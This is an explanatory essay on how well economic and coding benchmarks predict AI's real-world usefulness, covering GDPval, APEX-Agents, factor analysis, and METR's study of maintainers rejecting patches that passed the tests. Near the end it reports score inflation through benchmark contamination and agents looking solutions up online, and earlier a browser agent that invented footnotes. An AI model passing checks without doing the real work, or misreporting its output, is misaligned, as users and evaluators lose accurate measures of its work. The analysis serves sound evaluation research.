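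With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, she would be slower than without AI. The break-even win rate is about 28%, so on these assumptions a model's score could rise from zero to 28% without saving any time. Each percentage point above that would save about four minutes per task. The formula is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes and treats every losing draft as worthless. But it shows how a benchmark might predict impact well over only part of its range of scores.

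### One task from brief to grade

To build *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects for five to ten days each. The teams sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides, with one person playing the client. The material from each project became a "world", with an average of 166 files and nine applications. Experts then wrote tasks that an agent can only do by using the material in that world.

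In one short example, the agent has to report the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, to two decimal places. It must use the share price implied by a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that values a company by the cash it should generate in future, and the diluted earnings per share from the annual accounts with a particular date. The agent has to find both documents among the project's files and divide the price by the earnings. If the implied price were $24 and earnings were $0.80 a share (these figures are invented), the answer would be 30.00.

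A second AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then compares the reply with an expert's checklist and marks each item as met or not met. It doesn't see how the agent reached its answer. Checklists have about four items on average, though a task that requires a single number may have just one. The agent passes only if its reply meets every item. Each agent attempts each task eight times, so one that gets the ratio right six times scores 75% on this task. The leaderboard shows the average over all 480 tasks.

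Dividing the share price by earnings is trivial, so the difficulty lies in finding the right files. However, the brief specifies which share price and earnings figure to use, which an analyst might otherwise have had to decide. Without those instructions, several answers would be defensible, and graders couldn't use a simple checklist. Realistic benchmarks generally have this problem, because making a task precise enough to grade often means doing part of the work for the model.

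The grading seems reliable. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 decisions. It was also the top scorer at release, with 24.0%, so it may favour its own answers. Vidgen and colleagues found only one case in 84 where it wrongly passed itself, but that's a small sample. The time estimates are less reliable. Other experts who did 96 of the tasks from scratch took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours.

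### Projects that clients had already paid for

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, took their tasks from finished freelance projects instead of writing new ones. They recruited experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and paid them for samples of past work, including the brief, the input files and the finished product. One freelancer had spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The median project time was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The freelancers reported their own times, but Epoch AI notes that these fit well with what clients paid.

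Evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether the AI's is worse than a reasonable client would accept, about as good as the freelancer's, or better. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that an AI design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agree with one another more than 94% of the time. But because almost every AI project fails, two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

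The Remote Labor Index uses real projects, but they aren't a random sample of remote work. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed contact with other people, projects whose success only shows later (such as improving a website's search ranking), and projects that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web viewer. The web viewer requirement ruled out back-end programming, which is probably one of the things AI does best.

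### Why the scores were so far apart

The top scores of 74%, 30% and 4% come from a review that Epoch AI published in February 2026, and they are now outdated. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, Claude Fable 5 has since reached 16.1%. But it's still worth asking why three tests of economic value gave such different results in the same month.

The choice of model explains little of the gap in scores between benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 23% on APEX-Agents, although it ran with a higher effort setting on GDPval. Task length doesn't explain the gap either. Models do worse on longer tasks within GDPval, and the Remote Labor Index has the longest tasks and the lowest scores, but models fail APEX-Agents tasks far more often than GDPval tasks, even though the APEX-Agents tasks are much shorter.

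GDPval and APEX-Agents differ partly because they define passing differently. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% on APEX-Agents even though it met 39.5% of the checklist items on an average task. On GDPval, an expert can prefer the model's document despite a mistake in it if the human's version seems worse overall. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own AI system, similarly describes GDPval as emphasising the quality of the finished product and APEX-Agents as emphasising persistence through many files under strict criteria.

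APEX-Agents tasks are also hard on purpose. The experts who wrote them could test drafts on leading models and revise the tasks in response. Epoch AI says it's unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of ordinary work. If a lawyer's typical two-hour task is easier than these, a model that scores 30% could do more than 30% of those typical tasks.

Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are probably so far apart mainly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of output. The passing rule can't explain the gap, since both measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing in standard office formats, while Remote Labor Index tasks mostly involve multimedia, which models handle much worse than text. A marketing department and a video studio could therefore both be right to draw opposite conclusions from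 the two scores.

Even two tests from the same company can produce very different scores. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes Mercor's earlier benchmark, which covers the same fields as APEX-Agents (investment banking, consulting and law) plus primary care medicine. GPT-5 scored 67.0% on the earlier benchmark and 18.3% on APEX-Agents. Partial credit would have raised the APEX-Agents score only to 32.9%, so most of the drop must come from other changes in the tasks and setup. None of these percentages measures the share of a profession's work that AI can do.

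### What the tasks leave out

In GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the model gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Epoch AI notes in its review that people usually go back and forth to find out what a client wants, agree on the requirements and respond to feedback. They also have to consider their company's policies and strategy, which none of the three benchmarks include. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files relevant to the task. APEX-Agents adds duplicates, half-finished documents and material from unrelated projects, but Epoch AI can't say how closely this resembles the disorder of files in a real office.

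Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much GDPval's clear instructions help by cutting its prompts to 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower on the shortened tasks, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much worse a model does when a task is more like an ordinary request from a manager. The shortened tasks are still a mild version of such a request, because the model had the necessary files and only had to navigate them.

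Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks also rarely test interaction with other people, although most jobs depend on it, and concentrate instead on getting information and working with computers. In Mercor's own survey, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spend their working hours. Only 47% of that time went on core activities, and the rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. APEX-Agents draws its tasks from the core activities, so even a perfect score would cover less than half of the working week. AI might still help with the rest, but APEX-Agents doesn't measure that.

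GDPval excludes tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication between people, and some of these exclusions may be what limits real-world impact. Wan and colleagues used language models to simulate workers going through their tasks step by step with a chatbot, and recorded what limited the time saved. Apart from the limits of chatbots, such as being unable to handle physical objects, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. If that's right, GDPval scores could keep rising while the main obstacles at work remain. However, the evidence is weak because the workers were simulated.

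Epoch AI nevertheless expects progress on these benchmarks to correlate with how useful AI is in practice as an assistant for isolated tasks. It doesn't think high scores would mean that AI can replace whole jobs, and it compares the three benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a small part of software engineering. If models reach top scores, Epoch AI expects professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers have begun to do.

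Epoch AI based this judgement on reading the tasks and on what happened in programming. It didn't correlate scores with any measure of usefulness. The judgement seems plausible, but it could also be true of exam questions if scores on academic and economic tests mostly rise together. So it gives some reason to trust the newer benchmarks, but not much reason to trust them more than the older ones.

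### Whether better tools would raise the scores

Low scores may also reflect weak harnesses. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents had a one-hour time limit and lacked much of the software they needed. One harness ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. Another steered agents towards particular tools for images and video. An agent that used Google's Veo 3 to make a video would lose marks for Veo's mistakes, such as garbled text.

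The benchmark's builders later gave agents more software and much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent in the original tests. This small gain, from a better setup and a newer model combined, suggests that the early scores were low mainly because the models couldn't do the work. Professional design software could still produce larger gains.

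The APEX-Agents harness gives models dozens of special tools, many of which just repackage standard programming libraries. Epoch AI suspected that models would do better if they could write code directly. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran all 480 tasks with several interfaces, including a plain command line. It concludes that the flexibility to write code directly may help more with coding and with work across several applications than with reasoning about a professional field. The special tools are therefore less likely to be the main reason for low scores on APEX-Agents.

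GDPval gives the clearest estimate of how much a simple fix can improve a model's work. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting them. They also let the model produce four versions and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. The black squares disappeared, and the prompting raised the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work by five percentage points.

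Five points is a useful gain, but it's small next to the gap between 74% and 4%. The best possible harness also may not be the right one for predicting impact. If an office gives its staff an ordinary chatbot, a test with that chatbot is a better guide to next month's productivity. The best harness matters more for forecasting what firms could do in two years, since they will probably have better tools by then.

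### A trial on one person's job

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get around the limits of benchmarks by testing AI on three tasks from his own job. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), he describes spending 30 to 60 minutes on each task and asking whether he would use the result in practice.

For the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. It produced a working site, but many of the predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing. For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 had to turn survey data into an article. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, which is more help than any of the three benchmarks allows. The second round of changes fixed some problems and introduced others, and he decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier.

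The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. The job takes him about two hours, and he describes it as mostly boring. Claude couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

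Ho gave AI an even chance of completing the website task by late 2027, the publishing task by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. The website task would take a person several days, and the publishing task two hours. If he's right, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a task will be for AI when the work involves moving between ordinary websites.

The trial was limited to three tasks and one judge, who knew which work was the AI's and had picked tasks he expected to be difficult. He also says he could have done more to help the models. The models date from late 2025, though Epoch AI later tested six newer ones and also found that none met its standard for employees.

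Like Adamczewski, Ho thinks that GDPval has fallen short as a leading indicator. GPT-5.2 matched the human experts within months of the benchmark's release, but AI's economic effects remained muted. He blames the need to run evaluations quickly and automatically, which favours tidy tasks. That explanation doesn't quite fit GDPval, where experts spend over an hour on each comparison. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effects. Patwardhan and colleagues note that technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

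## Whether economic benchmarks measure more than general capability

GDPval's tasks resemble paid work much more than exam questions do, but the two kinds of test might still rank AI models in nearly the same order. If so, an exam would identify the more useful model about as well. Researchers have used a method from psychology to find out how much the rankings overlap and whether economic benchmarks provide information that exams don't.

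### Why one factor dominates

The method is factor analysis, which grew out of the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Here the AI models are the test takers and the benchmarks are the test items. The researcher puts all the scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculates how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across the models. Then she looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors, that would produce those correlations. With a single factor, the formula is

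z = λ × f + e

where z is a model's score on a benchmark, f is the model's level on the factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor) and e is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If one set of loadings reproduces nearly all the correlations, one factor is enough. If the mathematics tests, say, agree with one another more than their loadings imply, she may need another factor. Random data also produce apparent factors, so a common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only those that are larger than the factors in random data of the same size usually are.

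One factor usually accounts for much more of the variation in AI benchmark scores than any other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks and reports that a single factor explains 75% of the total variance. In data from Epoch AI, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). This shared dimension is called the general capability factor, though the name doesn't mean that a model can do everything. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology also refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities.

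Some analyses find more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) covers 60 models on 44 benchmarks and, according to Zhu, finds eight, though its rule for deciding how many factors to keep is more permissive than parallel analysis.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives at least two possible explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that whatever improves a model at one task improves it at all of them. Or the abilities may be separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The essay finds a little evidence for separate abilities in a second, much smaller pattern in the data, which is only borderline significant. This pattern mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which do relatively well on tests where a model operates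 a computer and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. This fits with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

If one underlying ability explains the correlation, old exams should keep tracking usefulness at work until models saturate them. If the correlation instead comes from developers working on everything, it could disappear once they put their money into office work and lose interest in exams.

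Model size also makes scores rise together, but it is only part of the explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, an older benchmark whose tasks include recognising sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what each model's size would predict. Size also poorly predicted scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis, with an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for estimates based on the other puzzles.

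The factor's apparent dominance depends partly on how the scores are scaled. In Kearns's simplest analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests share. The largest factor explained only 41% after he transformed the scores to allow for their curved relationship with model size and included size in the analysis. The transformation probably caused most of this drop, because the transformed scores gave the same 41% even when size was left out. Kearns, however, interprets the original factor as a stand-in for size.

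### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into one number per model. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, using item response theory, a method that Epoch AI notes was originally for comparing students who had taken different exams. The basic formula, from Ho and colleagues, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 on the scale Ho and colleagues use, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.21 and a slope of 5, GPT-4o would score about 10% and GPT-5 about 90%. In practice the calculation runs the other way. The researchers know the scores and search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

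Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single capability number per model accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The exceptions suggest that companies specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicts, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Several Claude models also did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

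Ho and colleagues also found that the combined number predicts METR's time horizon better than most single benchmarks do. It accounted for 85% of the variation between models they had set aside for checking, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are largely software work. The samples were small, but this suggests that the test that looks most like an outcome may not be the best predictor of it.

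### Four economic benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu tested whether economic benchmarks measure anything beyond the general factor, using Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations (models under particular settings), of which 421 had enough scores to include. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

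Zhu counts four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench (tasks that require tools and a conversation with a simulated customer) and τ³-Banking (banking procedures that draw on a large collection of documents). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. APEX-Agents didn't qualify because only 26 configurations had a score on it, and the Remote Labor Index wasn't among the candidates. The results therefore don't cover the economic benchmarks on which models scored lowest.

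He fixed four hypotheses in advance, one of them in two parts.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Adjusting for release date weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | All four load mainly on a factor that parallel analysis keeps | Parallel analysis keeps only one factor | No |
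| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A clear improvement overall, and on most of the four | 81% of variance instead of 77% | Yes, with linear methods |

The R² of 0.505 means that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor.

We can conclude very little from the near miss on the third row. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, and counting each model once, rather than once per setting, raises the drop to 24 points. Zhu also says he chose the 15-point threshold after misreading Kearns's results. To his credit, he left it in place and recorded a failure. He saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data but deposited it publicly only afterwards, so the evidence for the timing is his own computer's file records.

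The fourth row shows the main structural result, which is that Zhu found no sign of a separate economic factor by the rule he had chosen, even after adjusting for release date. When he forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But a difficult coding test and a test of general knowledge that penalises wrong answers also loaded on that factor, both more strongly than τ²-Bench or τ³-Banking did, so "economic" describes it only loosely.

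For the last row, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, testing the predictions on models he hadn't used to fit them. A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance and three factors accounted for 81%, compared with 46% for timing and model size. The improvement from using three factors instead of the average was too consistent to be plausibly due to chance, and it also appeared when he counted each model once.

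However, the plain average predicts better than the factors with tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups. Its lead there is larger than the factors' lead in the linear analysis. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they made smaller errors. That seems reasonable, since 96 configurations aren't many for a tree-based method to learn from, but his plan hadn't specified which method to use.

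Oddly, the first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variance in economic scores, far less than the plain average did. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction. The plain average is probably a better measure of general capability here, even though the first factor explains a large share of the common variance.

Even with the linear methods, using several factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks at least as much, on average, as for the economic ones. So the leaderboard scores reflect more than one dimension, but this doesn't show that ability to do paid work is one of them.

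The 77% also doesn't show how well academic scores alone would predict GDPval, because the eleven benchmarks in the average include three economic ones. Withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would test this better, but Zhu acknowledges that he didn't do so.

### Why the structural and predictive tests disagree

Finding one factor is consistent with predicting better with three, because the two tests have very different standards for what counts as a real difference. Parallel analysis measures the size of a factor in benchmarks, so a factor of size 1 has as much variance as one benchmark. With 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks, the second factor in random data is larger than 1.57 about 5% of the time. Zhu's second factor therefore had to be larger than 1.57 to count, but its size was 0.91 before he adjusted for release date.

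A real difference between economic benchmarks and the others could easily be too small for parallel analysis to detect. Suppose the correlation is 0.85 among the four economic benchmarks, 0.85 among the other eight, and 0.75 between the two groups. The second factor would have a size of only 0.68, so parallel analysis would discard it. The correlation between the groups would have to fall to about 0.58 before parallel analysis kept a separate economic factor. The predictive test can detect much weaker patterns because it needs only a small, consistent reduction in error.

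The result of the structural test depends heavily on sample size. Kearns applied the same rule to 4,395 models and kept five factors, partly because factors in random data are much smaller in a sample that large. His puzzles also differ from one another in ways that the benchmarks on Zhu's leaderboard may not, so a bigger leaderboard would not necessarily produce an economic factor. Still, Zhu's failure to find one is much stronger evidence against a large difference between economic and academic benchmarks than against a modest one.

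A modest difference could still matter to a buyer. Zhu could predict GDPval scores well from the other benchmarks, but one version of xAI's Grok 4.3 beat its predicted score by more than a standard deviation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored noticeably below theirs. A buyer relying on a general index would misjudge how well models like these perform on GDPval.

### Whether questions about the right occupation help

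Wan and colleagues used their occupation-specific questions to test whether occupations need different abilities. If they do, questions about accounting should predict how models do on GDPval's accounting tasks better than a general test does. For this comparison, they used 50 questions for each of 43 occupations in GDPval, and an AI judge compared each model's answer with one from o3-mini, an OpenAI model.

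The average rank correlation between scores on an occupation's questions and GDPval scores in the same occupation was 0.67. The questions mostly predicted GDPval scores as well as or better than generic benchmarks did, and seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant. This is some evidence that the content of a test matters, but with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for one occupation has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than 43 independent samples would, because the same ten models appear in every occupation.

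This result is compatible with Zhu's because the two studies used different baselines. Wan and colleagues compared their questions with generic benchmarks one at a time, while Zhu used an average of the whole leaderboard. Averaging removes much of the effect of each benchmark's noise and quirks, so a single benchmark is easier to beat than the average.

Question format could also explain part of the advantage. Both GDPval and the occupation-specific tests score models by comparing whole answers, whereas many generic benchmarks check short answers against a key. Researchers could separate the effect of format from that of occupational knowledge by predicting GDPval's accounting scores from questions about nursing. If those predicted the scores as well as accounting questions do, knowledge of the right occupation wouldn't be the reason for the advantage.

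Other results from Wan and colleagues suggest that the occupation might not matter much. They also built 143 benchmarks from real user requests, each for one kind of work activity, such as developing teaching materials. These mostly ranked the ten models in similar orders. Only 37 of the benchmarks had a clear leader, and on 35 of those it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### What overlap between tests can't settle

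All these studies predict one set of test scores from another, so they don't measure impact. Zhu says that his results leave open whether the scores predict performance on real professional work. The close agreement between old and new tests doesn't show that they predict impact about equally well, because two strongly correlated tests can have very different correlations with impact.

Suppose an old test and a new one have a correlation of 0.79, like the average pair in Zhu's data, and the new one has a correlation of 0.80 with some real outcome, such as hours saved. The old test's correlation with the outcome must then lie between

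0.79 × 0.80 − sqrt((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.80²)) and 0.79 × 0.80 + sqrt((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.80²))

which is 0.632 plus or minus 0.368. The old test could therefore be a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.26, or an almost perfect one.

Both are possible because the new test's scores can be split into a part that the old test predicts, with 62% of the variance (0.79 squared), and a part that it doesn't, with the other 38%. If hours saved depend almost entirely on the second part, perhaps because it reflects how well models handle messy files, the old test predicts them poorly. If hours saved depend on what the old test measures, the old test predicts them better than the new one, because the second part only adds noise.

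Stronger overlap narrows the range more slowly than one might expect.

| Correlation between old and new test | Possible correlation of the old test with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.26 to 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0.42 to 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.88 |

The second row roughly matches Zhu's study, where the plain average of other benchmarks explains 77% of the variance in the economic ones, a correlation of about 0.88. With that correlation, if an economic benchmark had a correlation of 0.80 with hours saved, a general index could still have one as low as 0.42.

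The extremes are unlikely because they require the outcome to depend almost entirely on one part of the scores. If only the general factor connected the tests with the outcome, and both tests had the same loading on it, the old test's correlation with the outcome would also be 0.80. If the loadings were instead 0.83 for the old test and 0.95 for the new one, the two tests would still have a correlation of 0.79, but the old test's correlation with the outcome would be 0.70. The new test would then predict the outcome better only because it measures general capability more accurately, and a longer or less saturated exam might predict it just as well.

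## Why a passing score can overstate usable work

All these correlations rest on the assumption that a pass means the work was good. But the pass criteria that are easiest to apply can accept work that a colleague would send back. Software is a good place to check how often this happens because open-source projects have their own standard for accepting work. A maintainer, who looks after a project's code, decides whether to merge each proposed change, or patch, into it.

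### How maintainers judged patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a comparison between maintainers' decisions and the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from four of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between June 2024 and September 2025. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 patches as a rough check on this assumption. Those patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

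The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. It also told them not to worry about whether a patch included new tests, which favored the agents. The problems were small, and the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent reviewers, so METR measured how often they would accept good work. It gave them 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68.

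METR's results imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and wrote patches that maintainers accepted on about 23%. Dividing the 23% by 0.68 to allow for maintainers' own inconsistency raises it to about 34%. This cuts the gap from 35 points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

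This result is strong. Its biggest weakness is the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches and so has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's calculation doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap would still be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The gap also appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, to 43 in pytest, a testing tool. METR got similar results when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

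Some of the rejected patches worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug, despite passing the tests. The difference is even larger for time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

### Whether the gap is growing

The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the true difference could plausibly be from −1 to 20 points. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that hadn't led the benchmark when it was released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance instead rose 12.1 points a year faster than the test scores. METR says there is only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

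The level is much easier to estimate than the trend because every patch helps estimate the level, while the trend depends on comparing five models by release date. With 95 problems per model, each adjusted acceptance rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so a real improvement of 10 points between two models could easily show up as 0 or 20 points.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* interprets the same data more pessimistically. It compares three descriptions of the acceptance rates: a gentle upward slope, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a flat line. It leaves out one language model at a time, fits each description to the other four and measures the squared error in predicting the missing one. The flat line has the lowest error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope. The post concludes that language models hadn't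 become better at programming for over a year.

However, these errors correspond to typical misses of about 11 points for the slope and 10 for the flat line, which are nearly the same. The method also puts the slope at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before any of the other four models, so when it's left out, the slope has to be extended far beyond the remaining data to predict it. And the flat line has the smaller error even though it ignores the large increase in acceptable patches between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five models are enough to show that test scores overstate how many patches maintainers would accept, but too few to distinguish slow improvement from a step followed by no improvement.

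Judging patches only as acceptable or not can also hide progress. The share of acceptable patches barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of Opus 4's unacceptable patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. A developer can probably tidy up a working patch faster than repair a broken one, so the newer model might save her more time.

The time horizons don't show a clear trend either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was twice as long when graded by the tests as when graded by the maintainers. For the next four models, the ratios were roughly 5, 9, 20 and 6. A constant "messiness tax" between benchmarks and real work would make these ratios similar, but the estimates are too noisy to rule one out, partly because the benchmark has few long tasks.

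METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and revise their patches, and METR thinks that feedback or better prompts could fix many of the problems. So the study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. But feedback takes up a maintainer's time, and a patch that needs three rounds of comments may be worse than no patch. METR suggests measuring the time from problem to finished patch, with and without AI. It also says the gap makes the slowdown in its earlier trial with developers slightly less surprising.

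### A benchmark that grades maintainability

One response is to build maintainers' standards into the benchmark. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, which is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The description and the results are the company's own claims.

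For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those that a patch must meet before she would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges matters such as readability. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code to confirm that they fail, since tests that pass there don't detect the fault.

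In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Ordinary tests wouldn't have caught this because the output was identical, but the warning would split in two if somebody later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

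Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores on FrontierCode at release: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores don't estimate how often a maintainer would merge its patches, because even an acceptable patch loses points for minor faults. The share of patches without blockers must therefore be at least as high as the score. Lu and colleagues don't report how often human contributors would pass, which could matter a lot, since the equivalent figure in METR's study was only 68%.

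Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode reduces errors by 81% compared with SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but they describe the figure in one place as the rate of wrongly accepted patches and in another as all misclassifications. Outsiders can't easily check it because Cognition keeps the tasks private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version gives a score of zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online, but the published results still come from Cognition. FrontierCode probably measures whether code is maintainable better than SWE-bench Verified does, but there's no evidence yet on whether it predicts how much developers get done.

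### When developers aim at the benchmark

A grading rule that works well when a benchmark comes out may stop working once developers try to score highly on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The effect of test preparation on predictive validity depends on whether some developers prepare more than others. Suppose that useful skill varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and that luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. Scores then have a correlation of 0.93 with skill. If every developer trains on the test and gains 20 points without making its model more useful, every score is 20 points too high, but the correlation stays at 0.93. If the gains instead vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to skill, the correlation falls to 0.68. So Goodhart's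 law can widen the level gap without making the ranking less accurate, but uneven preparation does both.

The simplest way to inflate a score is contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training. This can happen by accident when the problems come from public code, as they do in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three models for up to 15 turns per problem to draw out any memorized details. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix almost exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given away too much. The audit shows that all three models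 had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentioned. In another, the tests checked for three bugs when the description covered only one. An excellent programmer would fail both unless she guessed the requirements the description left out.

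These faults increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the description didn't ask for but that a later version of the software had introduced. Remembering the software's history helped it pass a test it might not have passed on skill alone.

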